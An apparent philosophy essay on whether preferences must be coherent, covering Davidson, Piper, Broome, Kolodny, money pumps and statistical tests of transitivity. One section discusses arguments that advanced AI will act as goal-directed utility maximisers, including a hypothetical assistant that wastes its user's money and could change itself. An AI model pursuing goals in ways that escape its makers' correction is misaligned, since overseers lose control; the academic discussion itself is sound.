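Suppose she thinks she has found three such rods anyway. She could conclude that "longer than" is not transitive, but then she could no longer rank things by length, let alone give their lengths in numbers. She could decide that the test is a bad one, but then it is unclear what she meant by "longer". Or she could decide that the rods were not rigid. Davidson thinks she need not settle on one of these answers. The laws of measurement, taken together, help define what it is to be a system of rigid objects with lengths.

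An interpreter who thinks he has observed the officer's cycle has similar options. He can say that preferences are sometimes cyclic, that choices between pairs are a poor test of preference, or that she changed her mind or came to see the options differently between choices. Davidson did not think anyone could say clearly what should convince us that a person had cyclic preferences at a single time.

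This is a claim about what we could have grounds to attribute, and Davidson was careful not to make it stronger. He thought preference was a less extreme case than weight. In an essay on the philosopher Carl Hempel, he declined to say that decision theory is true by definition, or that it states part of what "prefers" means. He said only that we must strive to interpret "preferred to" as transitive, as we do with "longer than".

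One of his experiments, run with Merrill Carlsmith, suggests how easy this can be. People chose between every pair in a small set of alternatives, then faced the same pairs again over a series of sessions. The alternatives were too complicated for people to remember their earlier choices, and nobody received a pay-off until the end. Early on, some people's choices formed cycles, but these gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. When Davidson pooled each person's choices from all the sessions and counted the option picked more often from each pair as the one really preferred, he found almost no cycles. He concluded that we are apt to treat the early inconsistencies as slips.

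The result is also awkward for Davidson because pooling choices does not automatically remove cycles. If someone ranked the officer's programmes by lives saved in one session, by visible results in the next and by benefit to neighbours in the third, the pooled choices would form the officer's cycle. Davidson's subjects could therefore have shown a stable cycle, but they did not. If they had repeated one in every session, with no sign of changing their minds, they would nearly have provided the evidence he found so hard to describe. He could still have replied that they saw an option differently depending on what he paired it with.

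Patrick Suppes, who had run experiments on choice with Davidson, thought that Davidson made preference too dependent on language. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) argues that telling whether a man chose the apple because it was an apple, because it was red, or because it was on his left is an ordinary problem of experimental design. Physicists who think that a force is moving particles in a cloud chamber have to rule out other causes in the same way. Researchers also study animals' preferences among foods or sugar solutions without relying on verbal reports.

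Suppes is right that experimenters can often do without speech. But an experimenter who swaps the positions of two bowls and concludes that a rat prefers the sweeter solution still assumes that the rat has one preference that persists from trial to trial, so Davidson's argument keeps that assumption even without language. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (2008) opposes Davidson more directly by denying that explaining behaviour requires presenting a person's deliberation as conforming to norms such as transitivity. If that is right, an economist can assume transitive preferences where doing so predicts behaviour well and drop the assumption where it doesn't.

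### What the officer's cycle leaves unclear

If we know what someone prefers, we usually know more than what she would choose from a single pair. Suppose the board chooses among the three programmes while the officer is away, and she learns that it has chosen nets. Her predecessor, whose favourite was nets, would be pleased. The officer would be pleased if surgery had been the only other possibility and disappointed if schooling had been. If both were possible, her preferences don't settle whether she should be pleased or disappointed.

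Her choices from the three pairs also fit several interpretations. She may have exactly the preferences she reports. She may rank programmes by lives saved and have made a mistake when she compared schooling with nets. Or she may have no settled view and be swayed by whichever criterion comes to mind. If the choices were the only evidence, an interpreter might well favour the view that she made a mistake, since it makes her more coherent.

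But she can also explain to the interpreter how she reaches her preferences and predict what she will choose tomorrow. The best explanation is then that she has the preferences she reports. The interpreter reaches this explanation as Davidson recommends, by finding a largely coherent background of three consistent rankings and a rule for combining them. How she ranks nets among all three programmes remains unclear, and she may have no such ranking.

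Davidson's essay on Hempel allows for such a person. He wrote that some people are more rational than others and that those who lack this trait are still agents who have reasons and act on them. We can't call someone's reasons bad until we have worked out what they are.

### Piper's genuine preferences

Adrian Piper also ties coherence to having preferences, but bases the connection on logic instead of interpretation. On Piper's reading of Kant, the laws of logic limit what a person can coherently experience, including their preferences. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* reserves the term "genuine preference" for preferences that satisfy irreflexivity, asymmetry, transitivity, connectivity and ordinality. Connectivity requires the person to have compared the chosen option with every other option in the set. Ordinality requires that option to have a definite place in a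 ranking that runs down to a least-preferred option.

A genuine preference must also fit with what else the person is aware of. It must be logically consistent with her other thoughts at the time, which Piper calls horizontal consistency. She must also be able to bring it under her more general concepts and recognise it as part of her own experience, which Piper calls vertical consistency.

Piper then tries to derive a contradiction from a cycle. The officer prefers surgery to schooling and schooling to nets, so by transitivity she prefers surgery to nets. She also prefers nets to surgery, so by transitivity again she prefers nets to nets. In Piper's notation, preferring X to Y is preferring X-and-not-Y, so the officer prefers nets-and-not-nets, which is impossible.

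The derivation shows less than it seems to, because it uses transitivity twice and the officer does not in fact prefer surgery to nets. Piper treats transitivity as part of the concept of a genuine preference, so that someone who violates it has, on Piper's account, no genuine preferences among the three options. Piper does not claim that transitivity is a truth of logic, which would make cyclical orderings impossible, and accepts that people sometimes produce them.

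The officer still has preferences of a kind, though they fall short of a standard. Piper contrasts a genuine preference with a sudden yen, and accepts that many preferences fail some or even most of the criteria. *How Reason Causes Action*, a later chapter of the same book, defines a person as acting rationally when all the ends she acts for satisfy the consistency criteria, whether a desire, a resolve or a mere intention moves her. By this definition, an officer who funds nets because of her cycle is still acting, but irrationally.

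The standard also seems too demanding. The doctor with two job offers prefers the hospital job with the £500 raise to the same job without it. Piper describes a genuinely preferred option as one the person consistently prefers to every other option in the set, but the doctor does not prefer either hospital job to the research job. So when all three are on offer, she seems to have no genuine preference for the extra money. Most people would say that her preference for more pay is genuine and that her uncertainty about research does not affect it.

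### Incoherence and the disposition to revise

A theory that makes coherence part of having attitudes has to explain how people can be incoherent. Alex Worsnip's *What Is (In)coherence?* (2018) explains this by requiring only a disposition towards coherence. Roughly, a set of attitudes is incoherent if it is part of the nature of those attitudes that anyone who holds them all is disposed, under conditions of full transparency, to revise at least one. These conditions hold when the person knows that she has all the attitudes, is thinking of them together and is not deceiving herself.

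The test works well for the would-be shopper who believes she must leave now but doesn't intend to. We can easily imagine her in this state while she is distracted, but it is much harder to imagine her calmly reporting it without resolving the conflict. If she did, we would suspect that she no longer intended to shop.

Davidson's account of serious irrationality fits this pattern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, he thought of the mind as weakly partitioned, so attitudes in different parts need not conflict directly. A person with a partitioned mind can hold attitudes that she would revise if she brought them together.

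The officer is a harder case because she has already considered her preferences together. She can list all three, with her reasons for them, and feel no urge to change any. A defender of the test could say that she is disposed to revise them but that her attachment to her rule keeps the disposition from showing, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Otherwise, the defender must accept that her cycle is not incoherent by this test. Deciding between these answers requires knowing whether a disposition to avoid cycles is part of the nature of preference, which is the point in dispute. She would probably feel some pressure to revise if she had to choose from all three programmes, but that pressure might come only from the need to make a decision.

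### How much coherence preferences require

The simplest objection to making coherence a condition of having preferences is that people plainly have preferences even though they are recognisably incoherent. If a single cycle ruled out having preferences, learning about the officer's views on schooling should make us doubt that she prefers nets to surgery, and that doubt would be strange.

Davidson's condition is weaker. Lillehammer explains in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that, for Davidson, coherence comes in degrees, and the less coherent someone's attitudes are, the less determinate her thoughts are. When very little coherence remains, we cannot make sense of the person at all, which Davidson expressed by saying that too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about.

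Suppose the officer compares 20 programmes, which makes 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. She ranks them in a single order, except that nets, surgery and schooling, which are next to each other in the middle, form her cycle. Only one of the 1,140 groups then contains a cycle, and an interpreter can describe almost all of her preferences. Now suppose someone else decides each pair by tossing a coin. On average, a quarter of the groups, or 285, will contain cycles. An interpreter could list this person's choices but would have no reason to say that any of them expressed a preference between the programmes.

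The reply in terms of degrees is convincing, but it weakens the case for acyclicity as the minimum. Davidson's argument supports the claim that a being with preferences must be largely coherent, but it gives no reason to think that a single cycle rules out having preferences. The officer is well above any threshold of coherence that would distinguish her from the coin-tosser.

Davidson's argument also requires an assumption about what people value. As Lillehammer points out, any record of behaviour fits indefinitely many coherent sets of attitudes, some of them bizarre. The predecessor's choices might show that she wants to save lives, or that she wants as much netting in the world as possible. Davidson's interpreter rules out the second possibility by supposing that she responds to much the same features of the world as he does and cares about many of the same things. Davidson concluded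 that enlightened people who fully understood each other would agree on their basic values. Lillehammer argues that this holds only for a limited range of fairly basic values, and Davidson himself regarded questions of fairness and justice as remote from them. But even limited agreement is unwelcome to a Humean who hoped to explain what preferences are by their form alone.

### Broome's wide-scope requirement

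John Broome's account is compatible with the officer having all three of her preferences. In work that includes *Normative Requirements* (1999) and *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he distinguished two ways of stating a requirement of rationality. Applied to her cycle, they are:

- Narrow scope: if you prefer A to B and B to C, then rationality requires you not to prefer C to A.
- Wide scope: rationality requires you not to have all three of these preferences together.

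The narrow reading gives strange results for the officer. Because she prefers nets to surgery and surgery to schooling, she would be required to drop her preference for schooling over nets. By the same reasoning, each of the other two pairs of preferences in the cycle would require her to drop the remaining one. So while she has the cycle, she is required to drop all three preferences, although dropping any one would remove the requirement to drop the other two.

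Transitivity of strict preference gives an even odder result on the narrow reading. Because she prefers nets to surgery and surgery to schooling, she would be required to prefer nets to schooling. Her other two pairs of preferences would require her to prefer surgery to nets and schooling to surgery. If she met all three requirements at once, she would have the opposite cycle.

On the wide reading, there is a single requirement, which she can meet by giving up any one of her preferences. This reading has a further advantage. Suppose she prefers nets to surgery only because she dislikes the surgeon. On the narrow reading, this petty preference would help create a requirement that she stop preferring schooling to nets, however good her reasons for preferring schooling. On the wide reading, she can give up the petty preference instead.

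Critics of wide scope object that it makes all ways of becoming coherent equally good. The shopper who doesn't intend to leave could meet the requirement through wishful thinking, by ceasing to believe that she must leave now simply because she doesn't intend to. This objection has less force in the officer's case, because her three attitudes are all preferences and none is a belief about the world that the others should fit. If she ought to give up one in particular, the reason must come from what the preferences are about.

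### Whether there is a reason to be coherent

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny asked what reason anyone has to comply with such requirements. Rules of etiquette are also requirements, and someone can admit breaking one without admitting that she had any reason to follow it.

It is hard to find a reason to be coherent that applies every time. Suppose a donor promises the hospital £1 million if the officer keeps her cyclic preferences until Friday, and no broker is nearby. She has an excellent reason to remain incoherent and no obvious reason not to. A habit of coherence is probably useful for making plans, but that doesn't give her a reason to follow the habit when doing so does no good. Kolodny later wrote that it seems outlandish to put "psychic tidiness" alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge as something worth having for its own sake. Broome believed that people do have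 reason to be rational, but admitted that he had no good argument for it.

Davidson instead held that nobody could have attitudes without mostly conforming to the basic principles of rationality, so a person who violates one departs from her own standards. The criticism of the officer would then be internal. But someone who usually tells the truth has not necessarily accepted a rule against ever lying. Similarly, the officer can say that she mostly ranks things in order because doing so is usually useful, and that she never adopted a principle forbidding this cycle.

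Kolodny tried to explain why coherence seems to matter even if we have no reason to be coherent as such. On his account, when we call someone irrational, we point out that by her own lights she has reason to change. A person who believes she has conclusive reason to leave, but doesn't intend to, will recognize this at once. But the officer believes that one programme is worth preferring to another if it wins on two of her three criteria, so by her own lights she has reason to keep every preference in her cycle. Kolodny's explanation would apply to her only if she also believed that reasons for preference can't form a cycle.

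### Coherence as a by-product of responding to reasons

Benjamin Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017) avoids the problem by denying that there are requirements of coherence. On his view, rationality consists in responding correctly to the reasons available to a person. Incoherent attitudes are a sign of irrationality because at least one of them must conflict with those reasons.

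To apply this view to the officer, suppose that people have reason to prefer one option to another only if it is better, and that "better than" is transitive and asymmetric. If all three of her preferences were correct, nets would be better than surgery, surgery better than schooling, and schooling better than nets. By transitivity, nets would also be better than schooling, which asymmetry rules out. So at least one of her preferences is mistaken. This explains how a critic who knows nothing about malaria can tell that something is wrong, and it matters because the officer has reason to drop whichever preference is mistaken.

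Both suppositions are open to doubt. Perhaps nets and surgery are so different that neither is better, and the same is true of the other pairs. If reasons then permit her to prefer either option in each pair, her cycle involves no failure to respond to reasons. A defender of Kiesewetter's view could insist that she should have a gap between every pair. Her cycle would then be irrational, but so would ranking the three programmes in a consistent order out of personal attachment.

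Larry Temkin argued in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that "better than" may also fail to be transitive when different factors are relevant to different comparisons. Similarly, if the officer's rule were right, and winning on two of her three criteria made one programme better than another, her cycle would be the correct response to her reasons, just as Baumann thinks Fred's is. Anyone who believes that her cycle is a fault whatever the facts about value needs a coherence requirement that doesn't depend on reasons. Fogal and Worsnip's view, on which structural rationality is separate from responsiveness to reasons, allows for such a requirement, but Kolodny's question then arises again.

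### Which preference to give up

Even if the officer agrees that she should become coherent, she still has to decide how. She can do it by reversing any one of her three preferences:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking | Criterion with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling over nets | Nets, surgery, schooling | Lives saved per dollar |
| Nets over surgery | Surgery, schooling, nets | Visible results |
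| Surgery over schooling | Schooling, nets, surgery | Benefit to family and neighbours |

Each reversal brings her preferences into line with exactly one of her original criteria. Choosing which preference to reverse therefore means choosing which criterion should prevail, and the wide-scope requirement does not determine that choice. Kiesewetter's view does give her a basis for choosing, since it implies that she should reverse the preference her reasons count against. But to identify that preference, she has to compare saving a life with restoring someone's sight or keeping a child in school, which she would have had to do even without considering coherence.

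She doesn't even have to rank the three programmes by one of her criteria, because the requirement allows all six strict orders. She could rank them alphabetically (nets, schooling, surgery). To explain what is wrong with that, a critic would need facts about the programmes, such as how nets affect malaria.

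## How the description of options decides what counts as incoherent

Maurice prefers a week at home to a week in Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. John Broome discusses Maurice in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?*. If H stands for home, R for Rome and M for the mountains, Maurice's preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, the same pattern as the grants officer's.

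Maurice can defend himself by describing his options more finely. He can distinguish a week at home after turning down Rome (H), which is just a quiet week, from a week at home after turning down the mountains (H\*), when he would feel like a coward. His preferences are then H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H\*, an ordinary ranking of four options. If Rome, the mountains and home are all available, staying at home means refusing the mountains, so the menu contains R, M and H\*, and Rome ranks highest.

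The new description also changes what a money pump shows. Suppose Maurice is due to stay at home and meets the broker who asks for payment first. He can pay £1 to make the broker leave. Otherwise the broker will offer him Rome and, if he refuses that, the mountains. He would accept the mountains to avoid being a coward, so he would accept Rome to avoid the mountains, so he pays the £1. The officer paid for something she could have kept for nothing. If Maurice had refused every offer, he would have been at home as a coward, so his £1 bought him something he could not have had for free. (If he thinks paying off the broker is cowardly too, he will go to Rome instead.)

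### Splitting options without limit

People who seem to deserve this defence much less can use it too. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only a higher return. He likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He can remove this cycle by treating Fiat as two options, with "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" at the top of his ranking and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom.

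This works for any pattern of choices, even that of someone who decides everything by tossing a coin. If we label every option with the menu it is on, and with the date in case the same menu comes up twice, no option appears on more than one menu. We can then assign 1 to each option the person takes and 0 to each option she leaves. These numbers rank the options completely and transitively, and she always takes the highest-ranked option available. She cannot violate menu consistency either, because that condition applies only to choices from menus that share an option, and no two menus do.

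Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer a blameless week at home to the mountains, since he ranks H above R and R above M. But nobody can offer him that choice, because staying home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face a choice between the two options. He argued that if options can be split without limit, transitivity does not constrain practical preferences at all. A moderate Humean, who wants to criticise only combinations of preferences, would then have nothing to criticise in anyone's choices.

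### Differences that do not justify a preference

Broome's remedy is to limit which differences count. In one version, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In the other, which Broome calls a requirement of indifference, people may distinguish outcomes however they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in that way. Herb wants only a good return, and Fiat shares pay the same whatever he turned down to get them, so he should be indifferent between the two Fiat outcomes. Maurice may prefer one week at home to the other if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, because for Broome a difference counts when it makes an outcome better or worse.

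Broome treats the two versions as equivalent, but they have different results if acyclicity is the minimum. If Herb's two Fiats are a single option, he has a cycle of strict preferences again. If they are two options and he is indifferent between them, his preferences are:

Fiat (not Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat (not Volkswagen) ~ Fiat (not Renault).

One link in this chain is a tie, so Herb has no cycle of strict preferences and satisfies acyclicity. But he violates Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict preference. So someone who relies on requirements of indifference to count Herb as incoherent also needs a minimal coherence condition stronger than acyclicity.

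Both versions introduce judgements about reasons into a test meant to be purely formal. To tell Maurice and Herb apart, we have to decide that cowardice matters and that an investor's dislike of a particular pairing doesn't. A Humean cannot accept that any single preference is irrational, which is why Broome concluded that she must either allow any preferences whatsoever or stop being a Humean. Gustafsson makes the same kind of judgement in defending the money pump. When he says that it is irrational to care about not being exploited for its own sake, he requires the officer to be indifferent between nets with that feature and nets without it.

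Such judgements can be hard to make. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice would spend his week at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit them. If feeling silly makes the week worse, he has a reason to distinguish the two weeks at home. But we seem to need to know whether he may rationally distinguish them before we can know whether that feeling should count. And if Maurice's feeling counts, it is not obvious why Herb's hatred shouldn't.

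### Asking what the person cares about

In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by letting Maurice decide which differences between options matter. According to Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that staying at home means refusing the mountains. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or had noticed but didn't care about the refusal, his preferences would be irrational. If he does care, he should prefer staying at home without having refused the mountains to going there, even though he can never make that choice.

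Mamou objects that this preference is neither necessary nor sufficient. Mauricette has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But being in Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. Rome is the option that changes with the alternative, so nothing in her story suggests that she prefers any kind of week at home to skiing. Dreier could reply by asking about Rome instead. Mamou thinks people would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

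That burden seems acceptable when the person can say which option changes and why. Herb can't, because he has said he cares only about returns. The officer can't either if she thinks a net protects a child equally well whether the money could have gone to surgery or schooling. In both cases the person's own view of what matters rules out the split, so nobody else has to decide what is worth caring about.

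The officer could still remove her cycle by changing her preferences. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper describes Gertrude, who favours chocolate ice cream for its sweetness, vanilla for its taste and coffee for its texture, and seems to prefer them in a cycle. If she ranks sweetness above taste and taste above texture, she can rank chocolate first, vanilla second and coffee third. But to do this she has to decide how much each property matters, whereas Maurice only reports something he already cared about.

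Mamou holds that decision theory takes a description of the options as given and assumes that it includes everything relevant to the person. Maurice must therefore say which description is right. He is irrational if it is the one with three options, but not if it is the one with four. Broome's problem arises before the theory applies, so it doesn't refute a Humean who uses the theory.

This is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves the question of incoherence open until somebody has chosen a description of the options. In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but most also preferred that gamble to letting 400 die for certain. These preferences conflict only if saving 200 and letting 400 die count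 as the same option. Mamou points out that calling people inconsistent here assumes they care only about how many live and die.

The problem remains even in a theory that works with descriptions at any level of detail, such as Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where a broad option is worth the average of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a blameless week at home is worth 10 to Maurice, Rome 7, the mountains 5 and a cowardly week at home 2. If he thinks there is an even chance that he refused the mountains, "home" is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, which puts it between Rome and the mountains. His preferences form no cycle if he takes "home" in this general sense every time. But Mamou denies that rationality requires Maurice to do so, and when someone offers Maurice only the mountains or home, he knows which kind of week at home he would have.

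Filipović would give up fine-grained descriptions of options altogether and accept that requirements such as transitivity apply only in some domains. Transitivity could then apply to Herb's investment choices but not to Maurice's holiday choices. The requirement would constrain preferences in those domains, but somebody would still have to say which domains they are. Anyone who calls Herb's choice an investment, in which only the return matters, has already decided what he may care about.

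### The polite guest

Politeness can produce the same patterns as Maurice's fear of cowardice. In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had been another. So she would choose that apple from a menu of three options (either apple or nothing) but not from a menu of two (that apple or nothing), which violates menu consistency.

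In another of Sen's examples, which Mamou retells, the guest's choices form a full cycle. A friend offers the guest two desserts and will eat the one she leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples, she takes the small one so that her friend can have the big one.

This guest's choices are reasonable because she likes fruit and is polite. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, since nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

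We can redescribe her options without moral terms. "The last apple" describes what is in the basket, and "the big apple, leaving the small one for a friend" describes who eats what. Described this way, her choices are consistent. But an observer who knew nothing about manners would have no reason to mention how many apples were left rather than which side of the basket they were on. This matters if coherence is meant to help identify beings open to moral evaluation, because the guest would fail a test based only on descriptions of the fruit, and she would fail it because she follows a norm of considerate behaviour.

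### Changes of mind

An observer can also explain away a cycle by supposing that the agent's preferences changed over time. The officer compares nets with surgery, then surgery with schooling, then schooling with nets, and her preferences could have changed between comparisons. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that charitable observers can interpret any apparent violation of the consistency conditions as a change of preference. No behaviour can then violate the conditions. Piper quotes Davidson's remark that decision theory restricts only "a temporal cross-section of an agent's disposition to choose".

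Repeating the choices strengthens the evidence of incoherence but doesn't settle the matter. If the officer makes the same three choices every morning for a month, an observer can still call her coherent, but only by supposing that her preferences change several times each morning, always in step with the questions. We would normally reject this explanation because people's views about malaria and schooling don't change so quickly or so regularly. Her choices alone don't establish that stability, though. We have to assume it, and the assumption would be a poor one for other preferences, such as what she wants for lunch.

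### Machines and whole histories

Writers on AI have had a similar dispute. Some claim that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, and conclude that such systems will pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous. Thornley disputes the claim, while Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes the conclusion.

Suppose a machine just twitches on the floor. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and a something the machine could do next. Define

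U(h, a) = 1 if the machine would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The machine maximises this function perfectly, and any other machine would do the same with a function built from its own behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a simpler version, in which the utility function ranks the machine's actual history above every other. Both versions do for whole histories what Herb did for Fiat. Since a machine that twitches can maximise utility, we learn nothing about whether a machine pursues goals in the ordinary sense from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

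In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour is possible for a coherent agent, and illustrates the point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The traveller wanted to visit Paris and come home, so the airline hasn't money-pumped her. But Grace argues that coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

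She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Suppose an AI assistant buys its user an evening gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then gives up the mornings for a $1 discount. The user now pays $6 for what first cost $5. The assistant might have wanted this sequence of purchases. But suppose it actually wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weights these aims differently in different comparisons. Then it is wasting money it wants its user to keep. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so, even if an outsider could describe its choices as coherent. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and less wasteful rivals may displace it.

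Grace expects such changes to make an agent more consistent without making its aims strange. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one, and sometimes fifteen, will more plausibly settle on twelve than start valuing one peculiar sequence of trades for its own sake. It will then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively. This is a guess, and she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans still choose inconsistently after hundreds of thousands of years. She also doubts that an incoherent creature should always, by its own standards, want to become coherent. The officer, for example, is happy with her rule.

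Grace's reply weakens Shah's argument as a prediction of what AI systems will be like, but it depends on the assistant having aims that an observer could identify apart from its purchases. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy where they are, while the couple in the other are arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from the street, and only someone who knew the second couple were arguing would expect them to drive off.

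### Preferences and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour won't reveal her preferences to an observer who sees only that behaviour. They discuss computer programs designed to infer what people want from what they do. Such a program has to infer both a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is what she does.

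Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. The table applies their general forms to Maurice.

| What Maurice wants | How well he chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid boredom, fear and cowardice | Well |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed rule |
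| Boredom, fear and cowardice | Badly, because he chooses as if he wanted the opposite |

Watching Maurice for longer would not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what he would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. No pair that fits Maurice can be much simpler than a description of his behaviour, because the pair produces that behaviour. The second, third and fourth rows add only a line or two to such a description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of what he wants and reverses it again in how he chooses.

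They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for wine, and why it has a larger effect for chocolate. They don't prove this, and the whole result assumes a programming language in which simple operations take little code. But they only need to show that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible explanation, and the reversed pair seems enough for that.

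The same problem affects judgements of coherence. Maurice's choices, like the officer's, fit both a cycle and a consistent ranking with one mistake. Maurice's choices also fit his ranking of four options.

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share what they call normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Davidson's interpreter uses assumptions of this kind when he assumes that people are mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. But an observer who assumed that a person was mostly coherent in order to work out her preferences can't then report her general coherence as a discovery, though he may still discover a particular cycle in her preferences.

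### What to settle before a test

Before offering the officer any choices, a researcher testing her for coherence has to decide which differences turn one option into another, how long he expects her preferences to stay the same, and what would show that a choice was a slip. His descriptions must also be coarse enough for the same option to appear in more than one choice. If he decides these things after seeing her choices, he can always make her count as coherent by redescribing the options or by attributing a choice to a change of mind or a mistake.

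She can help him with most of this by saying in advance that a net is the same net whatever else she could have funded, that she doesn't expect to change her mind this week, and that she will correct any choice she regrets. If she then makes her three choices and corrects none of them, he has good evidence of a cycle. He doesn't need to decide whether nets are better than surgery, but he does need to trust her account of what she cares about, which is much more than a record of her choices. If a being can't give such an account, or its account is no more reliable than its choices, the researcher has to decide for it what counts as the same option, a change of mind or a mistake. Another researcher could reasonably decide differently and reach the opposite verdict.

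## How coherent people are, and what threshold agency could require

Suppose the researcher offers the officer a choice between nets and surgery on thirty mornings. She picks nets on twenty of them and says that none of her choices was a mistake. Acyclicity is a condition on preferences, so he has to infer her preferences from these choices. The obvious rule is that she prefers whichever option she picks more often.

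That rule can count someone's preferences as cyclic when they never are. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a thesis adviser whose student offers her a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day, which is beside the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Over the weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Yet on any one day she ranks the places by distance, and a ranking by distance cannot contain a cycle. The officer would show the same pattern if she used her three criteria in rotation. The researcher therefore needs a test that can distinguish varying preferences from cyclic ones.

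### Four models of variable choice

Psychologists have turned transitivity into several conditions on how often a person picks each option. Wasson and colleagues apply three of these conditions to language models, but the definitions apply to anything that makes choices.

- **Weak utility model:** there is a single ranking such that, for every pair, the person picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time.
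- **High-certainty model:** there is a single ranking that the person follows at least nine times in ten for every pair.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** if the person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then she picks A over C at least as often as she does either of those.
- **Random utility model:** the person may have a different ranking on each occasion, but it is always a complete and transitive one, and she always follows it.

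The table applies these models to five people choosing among the officer's programmes.

| Nets over surgery | Surgery over schooling | Nets over schooling | Weak utility | High certainty | Strong stochastic transitivity | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 98% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ | no | no | no | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | yes | no | no | no |
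| 100% | 100% | 90% | yes | yes | no | no |

The third row is the officer who rotates her criteria. The fourth looks more orderly, but no mixture of rankings could produce it. If someone ranks nets above surgery 90% of the time and surgery above schooling 90% of the time, she must do both at least 80% of the time, and on all those occasions she ranks nets above schooling. So she can't pick nets over schooling only 70% of the time. In general, if P(A, B) is the probability of picking A over B, the random utility model requires that

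P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

for any three options in any order. With up to five options, these inequalities are all that the model requires. The last row shows that it leaves no room for slips. Someone who always ranks nets first and schooling last, but picks schooling over nets by mistake one time in ten, violates it.

Strong stochastic transitivity follows from a more specific account of choice, in which each option has one fixed value for the person, and she compares the options after adding independent random noise from the same distribution to each value. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) calls this narrower account "random utility", a term that also has a broader use.

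Strong stochastic transitivity is too strong to serve as a minimum. Suppose the doctor with two job offers tosses a coin whenever she has no preference. She always takes the hospital job with the £500 raise over the same job without it, and she takes the hospital job without the raise over the research job half the time. The condition then requires her to take the hospital job with the raise over the research job every time, but she tosses a coin for that choice too. She fails the condition because of her preferential gap, although her preferences contain no cycle.

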